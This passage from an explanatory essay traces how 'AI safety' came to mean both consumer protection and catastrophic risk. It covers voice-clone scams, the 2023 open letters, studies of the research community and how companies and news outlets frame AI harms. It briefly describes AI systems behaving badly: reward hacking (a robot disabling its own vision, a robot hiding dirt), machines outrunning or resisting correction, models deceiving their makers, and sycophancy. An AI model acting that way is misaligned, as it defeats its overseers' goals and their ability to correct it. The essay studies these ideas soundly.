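# How the meaning of AI safety split between consumer protection and catastrophic risk

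## The two meanings of "AI safety"

"AI safety" refers to two different concerns about artificial intelligence. In the consumer-protection sense, it means protecting people from everyday harms such as fraud, data leaks, false output and harm to children. In the catastrophic-risk sense, it means preventing advanced AI from causing mass casualties, loss of human control or human extinction. Politicians, journalists and researchers use the phrase both ways, often without saying which they mean. Axios' June 2024 article *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* likened the phrase to "election integrity", in that everyone supports it but its meaning depends on who is talking.

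### A cloned voice and a runaway machine

In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, answered the phone and heard what she took to be her daughter sobbing. In Fox 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, she recalled being told that there had been a car accident involving a pregnant woman and that the authorities had confiscated a phone. The callers wanted bond money, and she lost $15,000. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that reproduces WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter's voice* (2025), describes the victims as a retired couple and the cloning as "purported", which is fair because the main evidence is that a mother recognised a voice. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, also monitors such cases. Its *AI Voice Cloning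 Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025) classifies the case as an AI incident because the use of an AI system led directly to financial loss and emotional distress. On 1 December 2026 Katsaros (2026) reported in *Βόλος* that an elderly woman in the Greek city of Volos had lost money and jewellery in a scam that used a clone of her grandson's voice.

Losses to AI scams are large, though nobody knows the exact amount. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) cites a Gallup survey which estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams of all kinds in 2025. Respondents said that AI or a deepfake played a part in 12% of the scams, though victims do not always know. The FBI counts only what victims report to it. According to AARP, the American organisation for older people, reported losses from AI-related scams came to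 $893 million, including $352 million lost by older adults. Fake family emergencies are a small part of this, and the FBI figure for them in Money's *The Scam Targeting Grandparents That Cost Victims More Than $5 Million* covers all "distress" scams, with or without AI.

This is a consumer matter because somebody sells the tool, outsiders can test it, and there are known ways to improve it. Arshad describes a March 2025 assessment in which Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, tried six voice-cloning products. Four let the testers clone a voice from publicly available audio, and checked consent only by asking the user to tick a box. The makers of the other two had taken steps to make cloning without consent harder.

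The concrete example of the catastrophic-risk sense is still hypothetical. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described an early version in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a government that trains a learning machine to decide when to launch its missiles. Enough real nuclear wars to train the machine would wipe out humanity, so it learns from war games instead. If the rule for winning the game differs from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country. It may also act so fast that its operators learn of the mistake too late to switch it off.

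Later writers kept the structure of the argument but left out the missiles. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sets out the usual version. As AI systems grow more capable, they will be able to pursue long-term goals without supervision. Almost any such goal is easier to reach with more resources, so the systems will tend to gather them, which will bring them into conflict with people. Experimenters have shown one part of this argument in small systems, which sometimes learn a goal other than the one their trainers intended. The claim that this will lead to a loss of control over civilisation is a forecast.

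### Four terms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. It is narrower than catastrophic risk. If a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen that killed a hundred thousand people, the attack would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would survive it.

Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Wiener wrote that before we start a machine we cannot easily stop, we should check that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we truly want. A system can be misaligned in this sense without being superintelligent. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a healthcare model that helped select high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers used patients' past costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients in the United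 States spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though the developers had worried about bias from the start.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators often define it by the computing power used to train it, since capability is hard to measure in advance.

AI ethics is the field that studies bias, fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI in use. Its best-known meeting is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT).

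### The researchers' quarrel, and the question of jobs

Researchers are split into two camps that are easy to equate with the two senses of "AI safety." *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a lasting divide between AI ethics, which has long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, and AI safety research, which mostly tries to anticipate the risks of new capabilities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) maps co-authorship and finds that over 80% of collaborations stay within one field.

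But AI ethics and consumer protection cover different ground. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that much ethical work on AI concerns power, legitimacy or transparency valued for its own sake, and does not aim to prevent harm. Consumer protection covers cases that a fairness audit would miss. A voice-cloning tool that copied every accent equally well might pass such an audit and still be just as useful to the Florida scammers. Most of the people who deal with a case like Brightwell's, such as police officers, bank staff and relatives, don't write papers or belong to either camp.

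Harding and Kirk-Giannini would rather drop the distinction and have AI safety cover all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, from bias to terrorism, so that funders and governments judge each project on its merits. The drawback is that the term becomes vague. In *AI safety* (2024), a Making Science Public blog post on the term's spread, Brigitte Nerlich notes a worry that a definition stretching from nuclear weapons to workforce skills will end up meaning nothing.

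Job loss fits neither meaning well, though in popular use it often counts as a safety problem. Consumer law deals with faulty or deceptive products, but a translator whose employer replaces her with software has bought nothing, and the software may work as advertised. Nor does her unemployment threaten human extinction. The remedies, such as unemployment insurance, retraining and collective bargaining, belong to labour policy. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) summarises the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by 96 experts. The report lists labour-market risk among "systemic" risks, beside market concentration and environmental damage, and puts loss of control under "malfunctions", with bias and unreliable output.

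People have long discussed job loss alongside machine takeover. In 1964 an interviewer for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* asked Wiener whether computers might get the upper hand over people, and then whether they would take many more jobs. Wiener saw a danger of the first "if we don't take a realistic attitude" and answered the second with "They will."

### Two traditions behind the word

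Engineers worked on safety for decades before anyone applied the word to AI. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) trace formal safety methods to the 1940s and describe their use in military technology and later in the Apollo programme. In failure mode and effects analysis, an engineer lists the parts of a machine, the ways each can fail and what would follow. Fault tree analysis starts with a possible accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

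Politics brought similar scrutiny to consumer products. Kroll and colleagues recall that carmakers blamed crashes on reckless drivers until Ralph Nader argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) that responsibility extended across the whole system, including the manufacturers. In 1966 the US Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for cars. Three tools from product safety carry over into the consumer-protection sense of AI safety: standards that a product must meet, tests against those standards, and liability, the maker's duty to pay when a defect injures someone.

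System safety, the branch that Nancy Leveson of MIT did most to shape, looks beyond the single product. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses Leveson's definition of a hazard: a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. Designers should try to make that state impossible, and reliable parts are not enough to do so. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem new to the 737 MAX-8 had already performed well on a military tanker. The subsystem differed in important ways on the MAX-8, the pilots were not told, and fatal crashes followed.

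The other tradition starts from the machine's own abilities. Samuel Butler predicted in the nineteenth century that machines might take control of mankind. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected that machines would at some stage take control, and dates the mathematician I. J. Good's first account of what he later called an "intelligence explosion" to 1959. When Wiener wrote in 1960, he had the example of draughts programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces this tradition from cybernetics through the transhumanist movement, whose members hope to improve human beings by technology, to today's community of AI safety researchers. The phrase "AI safety" seems to have come into use with the catastrophic meaning around 2014, though who then changed its meaning is disputed.

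The two traditions have more in common than their followers tend to admit. In one of Wiener's examples, a program runs a bottle factory for maximum productivity until unsold bottles bankrupt the owner, even though nothing in the factory breaks. Kroll and colleagues likewise hold that many accidents happen while everything works as intended, but they disagree with Wiener's successors about what to do. They argue that AI is not so novel that safety must start from scratch, that the remedies lie in organisations and incentives, and that talk of a disaster "from AI" draws attention away from real systems.

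The weakness of that position is that standards, tests and lawsuits all depend on people having time to watch a system, notice harm and correct it. Wiener argued that machines sometimes act too fast for this. Liability in particular applies only after harm has occurred, and nobody could bring a lawsuit after human extinction. However, the engineers' methods have a record of preventing accidents, while methods for controlling a machine more intelligent than its makers have no record yet.

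Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a concept loose enough for different groups to cooperate around without agreeing on its definition. That looseness matters when people write rules. Wang compared a 2022 White House blueprint for AI rights with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill about mass-casualty risks, and concluded that a model could satisfy either text and fail the other.

### How the catastrophic sense reached the public

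OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Use of "AI safety" in English-language news climbed steeply soon afterwards, according to Nerlich's timeline. In the spring of 2023, two short texts put the catastrophic sense of the term on front pages.

The earlier one is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signers included Elon Musk and, according to the institute's newsletter, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The letter eventually received more than 31,000 signatures.

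The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" covered more than the superhuman machines people remember it for. It asked about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and loss of control of civilisation. It also called for watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI, both of which a consumer advocate could support.

Some of the sharpest replies came from people whose work the letter cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues that the harms are "real and present" and follow from what people and companies do with automated systems. The longer extract in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* shows that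 the four agreed with several of the letter's proposals, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the proposals.

Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports two more objections. Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut took existential threats seriously but argued that AI would not need human-level intelligence to pose them, because systems already in use could affect decisions about nuclear war or climate change. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, defended planning for unlikely events with devastating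 effects.

Hendrycks's organisation published the second text on 30 May. In a single sentence of 22 words, its signers held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These signers were harder to dismiss than the letter's. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers.

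The sentence deliberately left out everything in the pause letter that concerned daily life. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that its preamble acknowledged many urgent risks and explained that concerns about the most severe ones were hard to voice. Hendrycks also said in the press release that the world must address harms already being felt. Few people who saw the headline probably read either remark.

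Critics responded with their own statements. The signers of an open letter described in Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* objected to the attention given to Hinton's warnings, and wrote that his remarks continued a long history of ignoring alarms from anyone who was not "a masculine tech executive". In June the FAccT conference published a "Statement on AI Harms and Policy". According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, more than 150 academics and practitioners signed it, pointing to algorithms that deny people healthcare and to existing tools for auditing such systems. Alondra Nelson, a signer and former White House science adviser, added that present harms and uncertain future ones both warranted urgent attention.

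Tegmark and Nelson agreed in principle that both kinds of risk matter. The two sides disagreed about whether talk of extinction takes attention away from harms AI does now, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. Quotations cannot settle this, because the hypothesis is about what audiences do after they hear warnings about extinction.

Different kinds of evidence answer different parts of the question. Researchers can sort papers, news stories and company documents by fixed rules and count how often each sense of "AI safety" appears, but the counts don't show how readers understood the documents. Surveys show what people worry about, or at least what they say when an interviewer describes a particular risk to them. Experiments can test whether reading about one danger lowers concern about another. Laws show what legislators acted on, whether or not they called it "safety". A statute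 against cloned voices protects people like Brightwell even if it never uses the word, and a bill with "safety" in its title may do nothing for them.

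## How researchers and companies have used the term

People who have worked on AI risk for years disagree about how "AI safety" came to have two meanings. Three of them have given public accounts of the split, and each holds a different group responsible.

David Krueger, an AI researcher who has long worried about human extinction and who joined Britain's AI safety institute as a founding research director, thinks his own side broadened the meaning of AI safety. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he writes that the term came into use around 2015. He sees this as an effort to make worries about extinction respectable by including problems such as "making self-driving cars not crash", and gives the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. The effort succeeded, which later caused trouble. People in Krueger's camp popularised the phrase "AI existential safety" to undo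 the dilution, but Yarin Gal, who held the same post at the British institute, described his field as AI safety and left out the word "existential".

Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes a guess by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, that bias researchers were stretching every term for work against extinction "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". Yudkowsky finds most of these researchers scornful of extinction risk. He wanted separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making sure that banks lend fairly. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, agreed that people should be more precise, but accused nobody. He said they should talk about deepfakes if that is what they mean.

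Alondra Nelson told Albergotti the opposite, that "AI safety" had always had a broad definition. In her account, academic researchers first worked out its scope, and the trust and safety teams at technology companies, who deal with abuse on their platforms, built on that. She said Britain's institute then tried to narrow the work to technical problems in future advanced systems.

Old texts can show what the term covered in a given year, though they are much poorer evidence of motive.

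### The 2016 paper

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and the first of them, Dario Amodei, later became head of Anthropic. They explained five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

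- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: its makers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it cannot ask people about every object it finds, and has to learn from a few answers that it may throw away a sweet wrapper but not a phone.
- Safe exploration: it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
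- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

All of these are mundane, but several come from older worries about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues describe reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", in which a machine seizes control of its own reward signal, and they note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies very advanced AI, had already worked on it. Roytburg and Beck Miller, in their study of research networks, connect the side-effects problem with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined machine that makes paperclips regardless of the consequences, and scalable oversight with the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence.

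This fits Krueger's version well. Amodei and colleagues wrote that public discussion of accidents had focused on extreme scenarios such as superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. They thought such scenarios were unnecessary for discussing accidents productively and could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They also thanked Krueger for detailed feedback, so he knew the paper well. The need for respectability was real too. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, leading researchers thought little of such work. In its summary, Andrew Ng considered the work a waste of time, and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement in 2023, considered it "probably kind of" a waste of time.

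It is harder to tell whether the authors were seeking respectability. Their stated reason was that experiments on current systems would help with both short-term and long-term risks. They may have believed this, or it may have been a tactful way to present the work. They also remarked that people "often" called the prevention of accidents "AI safety" in public discussions, which suggests that the broader use was already current when they wrote. The introduction mentions self-driving cars, Krueger's example, only as an area of technical progress.

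Yudkowsky's version fits the record less well. Near its end, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, lists "related problems in safety": privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. The fairness entry asks how to keep machine-learning systems from discriminating. The paper therefore listed discrimination as a safety problem almost eight years before Yudkowsky complained about bias researchers, and its authors had ties to people worried about extinction (the Future of Life Institute paid for part of one author's work). According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues broadened "safety" further in 2022, adding questions about monitoring and systemic effects. Two of Hendrycks's co-authors had worked on the 2016 paper, and his organisation later published the extinction statement.

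Scholars of bias and justice began to claim the word "safety" only later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), by Raji and Dobbe, matched the definitions of three of the original paper's five problems to real cases and looked for difficulties that the original framework had missed. Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar argued in *Science* in July 2023 that making advanced AI safe also means protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. Yudkowsky is right that such people wanted the broad meaning in 2023, though there is no evidence that they wanted it for a destructive purpose.

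People who care about AI's present harms were not united behind the term either. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023), Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, advised them to "resist the broad political banner". He feared that campaigns about surveillance and workers' power would shrink into a routine of audits and risk reports. He compared this to the Truman administration's defence of Black Americans against mob violence, which invoked a "right to safety" from lawless violence. In the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account, which Chen follows, this legitimised lawful violence, and reformers ended up modernising the police. Yudkowsky had the opposite concern, that a merged term would derail the work against extinction.

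Nelson's "always" is too strong. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy and fairness but called accidents "another class of problem" and covered the other topics in one short list near the end. Albergotti writes that for most of the past decade a small group used "AI safety" for catastrophic risks, while people who studied bias and surveillance thought of themselves as working in separate fields. Nelson has a better case for the word "safety" alone, which engineers and platform staff used broadly long before. Her charge against Britain is weaker. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on existential danger, dates its formal beginnings to the 2000s, so the narrow concern is much older than the institute. Fearnley and Habli (2025) also point out in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the institute's own list of safety-relevant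 matters included biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

Krueger's version is the most accurate, with one amendment. The researchers who widened the term in 2016 mostly extended it to cover reliable engineering. Other people argued that justice and democracy are safety matters, after governments had begun to write policy under the name "AI safety".

Some people who feared extinction stopped using the term "AI safety". In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, one of them prefers "alignment", partly because people misunderstand "AI safety" as a demand for a machine that is harmless but useless. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) The same writer already saw the meaning of "alignment" shifting and expected to need a new word soon. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI alignment" had become the more popular and more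 specific term for work to prevent extinction. More recently a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

The term's shifting meaning makes surveys from different years hard to compare. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of machine-learning researchers that described AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Of those who answered, 68% wanted the field to have a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The surveyors warned that a difference in definitions might account for the rise.

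### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller set out to measure whether the researchers behind the two meanings of AI safety work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, nine of them on machine learning or language processing and three on ethics or security. From surveys of each field they drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and kept the papers that matched at least one. In a test on 225 papers they had sorted by hand, the keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also matched far too many papers on neither subject. They therefore had a language model read each remaining title and abstract and remove the off-topic papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

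They then scored every paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of keywords it matched. A paper that matched only safety keywords scored 1, a paper that matched only ethics keywords scored 0, and anything in between counted as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Each author also got a score, calculated the same way from their papers.

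Homophily is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller measured it in a co-authorship network, which links any two authors who have written a paper together. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of links joined two authors in the same category. Chance alone would produce some of this, so they repeatedly shuffled the category labels at random and also rewired the links, and hardly ever got a figure as high as the real one.

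Other figures in the study make the gap look smaller. Just over half of those 4,564 authors (51%) fall into the mixed category, which does not fit well with a picture of two isolated camps. Roytburg and Miller stress that few people connect the fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure is 53% when the labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from a few people writing a great many papers. Among pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected within five co-authorship steps, against 21.5% expected by chance. The share is only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure they are slightly farther from each other than from safety researchers.

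Roytburg and Miller's "safety" and "ethics" labels only roughly match the line between catastrophe and everyday harm. Their safety keywords include "existential risk", but also "distributional shift", "interpretability" and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into breaking its own rules). Their ethics keywords include "deepfakes", "misinformation" and "job automation". In their instructions to the language model, they gave a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content as an example of a safety paper. So a paper on detecting cloned voices like the one that fooled Sharon Brightwell would probably count as ethics, and a paper on stopping a chatbot from insulting customers would probably count as safety. The study does show a divide between technical work on how models behave and work on what AI does to society.

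Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship has limits as evidence. Two people can read, cite and argue with each other for years without writing a paper together, and people mostly write with colleagues from their own laboratory. The 83% homophily might also be normal for neighbouring fields, so a comparison with another pair, such as computer vision and language processing, would help. But the true separation may be wider than the measured one, because the data leave out journals, preprints and company reports. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem of their own outside the universities, much of which conference proceedings would miss.

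### What the safety papers are about

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, looked at the content of the research. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases of academic literature for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed references from 11 influential papers, including the 2016 paper. They found 2,666 papers in the databases and 117 through the references, and kept the 383 that cited the need for safe AI as a motive and had results that applied beyond one narrow use.

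Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the AI safety papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with models that fail because of noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or blurred or unusual images. Next came lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing why a model behaves as it does, and then systems built to the wrong specification. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", held the papers on machines that resist correction and the few that directly discussed containing a malevolent superintelligence. They conclude that AI safety research is a natural extension of older engineering work on reliability, and that tying it to existential risk shuts out researchers who don't share that fear and could turn people who doubt extinction against safety measures altogether.

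Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh provide good evidence against the idea that AI safety research consists mainly of worry about extinction, but two features of their method favor that result. They searched for "robust", a common word in statistics, which will bring in many papers on noisy data. Screening for motive must have removed some of these papers but perhaps not all. They also left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, the websites where much of the discussion of extinction takes place, and they say so. The search is also dated, since they ran it when ChatGPT had been out for less than a year.

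The review also does not show that safety researchers were working to protect consumers. Its rule against narrow applications would exclude most work on problems such as recognising fraudulent phone calls. The remaining research is largely about making models perform properly when their data change or an attacker interferes. This work can serve both a bank's customers and people who fear losing control of AI, which may be why researchers with such different aims could share the word "safety" for so long.

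### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, offer a general explanation for the spread of the term, using the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of concept creep. Haslam noticed in 2016 that words for harm tend to expand in two directions. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression among children, aimed at someone weaker. People later applied it to milder cases, such as acts that were unintended or happened only once, which Haslam calls vertical creep. They also applied it to new kinds of case, such as adults at work and messages online, which he calls horizontal creep.

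Fearnley and Habli start from the definition used in safety science, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health includes death, injury and severe psychological damage. International standards for electronic control systems and for cars use the same idea. Fearnley and Habli argue that, measured against this definition, the meaning of safety in AI has crept horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to include emotional wellbeing. As evidence of vertical creep, they cite researchers who propose that safety tests for chatbots should cover offensive language or the effect on a user's mental health.

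The vertical half of the argument is convincing. A traditional safety engineer would check whether a cockpit display exhausts the pilot, but would be unlikely to ask whether the autopilot makes him lonely. A chatbot, unlike a lift, can do that sort of harm, so it makes sense that the threshold moved when the product changed.

The horizontal half of Fearnley and Habli's argument has a flawed starting point. Concept creep is a change over time in how the same group of people uses a word, but Fearnley and Habli compare the word's use in safety engineering with its use in AI. They grant in a footnote that part of what they describe is a shift of context. If "AI safety" entered the AI field with the catastrophic meaning, then the term started with extinction and later spread to smaller, more ordinary harms, first a broken vase and then an unfair loan. Fearnley and Habli also name technical progress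 as the main cause, but Wiener was already writing about machines escaping control in 1960. And because they work from selected quotations, they cannot say how common each usage was in any year.

Fearnley and Habli see both benefits and drawbacks in a broad notion of safety. It leads developers to look at how different risks combine. It can also improve a company's safety case, because the company has to spell out which harms it means. A safety case is a document that argues, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. For the drawbacks, they cite John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, who complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that the word now stretched to "pretty much all values under the sun". A vague word can also be convenient for companies, and Fearnley and Habli adopt the term "safetywashing" for presenting a general improvement in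 a model's abilities as progress in safety.

### A community rather than a concept

If no definition of AI safety fits, one can ask who uses the term. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) treats AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. According to the paper, this community grew from the early 2000s out of three overlapping interests: effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future; and the study of existential risk.

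Ahmed and colleagues studied four places where this community recruits people and produces its knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. In the typical path they describe, a computer science student who cares about ethics joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings reading forum papers on how to make them safer. Later she realises that the same circle is shaping what journalists and policymakers think about AI. The community also benefited from funding by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who paid for many of its projects in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community kept going.

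Unlike definitions, this approach explains why "AI safety" on a job advertisement or a grant can suggest a worldview as well as a subject. It also helps explain why people who study bias might avoid the label even when their work prevents harm. But its findings depend partly on which sources researchers choose. Anyone who studies the forums and prize competitions of people worried about extinction will find a community with that worry, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who left the forums out, found engineers working on noisy data. Gal, who called himself a safety researcher but left out the word "existential", fits more easily with the second group, though he and Krueger held the same post at the same institute.

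### How chatbot companies present safety

Companies have less reason than researchers to choose between the meanings. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, collected by July 2025. They are the top 25 results from searching each company's website for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation), and include 38 news updates, 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research pages. The paper uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text distributes power and blame as well as what it claims.

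The method produces interpretations, not counts, and covers only what the companies tell the public. The researchers also included documents that never use the word "safety", so they can show how the companies talk about the whole area but not exactly what the companies mean by the word.

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write about bias, toxic language, private data, jailbreaks, biological weapons and systems that deceive their makers, and treat all of it as one ongoing job of testing, monitoring and improving. OpenAI presents its safety material alongside a promise to business customers that it doesn't train on their data by default. Anthropic gives priority to testing whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and also raises concerns about "sycophancy", a model's habit of flattering its users. One Google document explains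 misaligned goals with the example of a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet because its maker told it to remove visible dirt as fast as possible. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a similar example in 2016.

A broad meaning of "AI safety" is useful to a company. Google could move most of its Responsible Innovation Team, an AI ethics group, into Trust and Safety, as Albergotti reports, and still say that the work continued under a familiar name. The broad meaning also hurts politically, because it puts disputes over how an image generator depicts race under the same heading as bioweapons, and conservatives can dismiss all of it as "woke".

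De and colleagues are most critical of how the companies handle responsibility. The companies' documents spread responsibility for preventing future harm among many groups. Developers test their models before release, users report problems and learn not to trust the output too much, governments write guidance, and outside experts give advice. The companies say much less about who must explain or pay when a product has already hurt someone. OpenAI writes that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and justifies releasing systems gradually and learning from how people use them. De and colleagues read this as leaving room for failure, though the same is true of most complicated products, and aircraft makers also learn from service records.

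The companies often compare AI with aircraft. Anthropic cites flight tests for new planes and radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations as models for testing AI. Regulators can ground a plane or close a nuclear plant, but the companies are more guarded about regulating AI. Anthropic supports rules against catastrophic risk but wants them "as surgical as possible", and warns against letting people associate them with burdensome rules. Google advises governments to be cautious about liability and to change the general rules only after thorough research has shown that existing contract, tort and other laws fail.

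## Which AI harms the news covers

Between 2022 and 2024, journalists wrote much more about everyday harm from AI than about catastrophe. In the largest count, half of the English-language articles that reported a harm dealt with effects on society, such as lost jobs and deception, and about one in fourteen dealt with human extinction or loss of control. The researchers who made these counts sorted the harms that articles described, but did not record whether journalists called any of them a safety problem.

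### How researchers count harms

Researchers use the term "content analysis" for this sorting and counting by fixed rules. People used to do all the reading, and they still did for *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), where three graduate students read 208 newspaper articles and recorded up to 40 features of each.

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos searched GDELT, a database that tracks online news around the world, for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 keywords, such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition". This gave them 1,218,058 web addresses. They kept only those from national news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating site, had placed on a left-to-right political scale, which left 163,314. Paywalls and dead links blocked most of those pages,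 so they collected the text of 42,853 articles, about a quarter of the remaining addresses.

A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then picked out the articles that described any effect of AI on people, good or bad. It wrote a one-sentence summary of each harm in those articles and put each summary into one category. It found 47,731 harms in 16,312 articles from 27 countries.

To check GPT-4o's labels, two of the researchers each sorted the same 1,060 summaries by hand, working alone, and compared the model's labels with their own. The two researchers agreed with each other almost perfectly, with a score of 0.97 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They started from a list of AI risks that other scholars had drawn up from eight government policies and 16 company policies, and added 16 categories for harms the list lacked, including existential risk and environmental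 damage.

### Twenty-seven countries

Societal risks appear in 50.6% of the 16,312 articles, and legal and rights risks in 32.9%. Cognitive risks, such as overreliance on chatbots and damage to mental health, appear in 14.2%, and content safety risks, such as child abuse material and hate speech, in 8.29%. Existential risks appear in 7.24% and environmental risks in 1.86%. The shares overlap because one article can report several harms.

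The narrower categories show what journalists wrote about most:

- Economic risks, which cover jobs and financial markets, appear in about 25.3% of the articles.
- Deception and manipulation, which cover fraud and political lies, appear in 18.5%.
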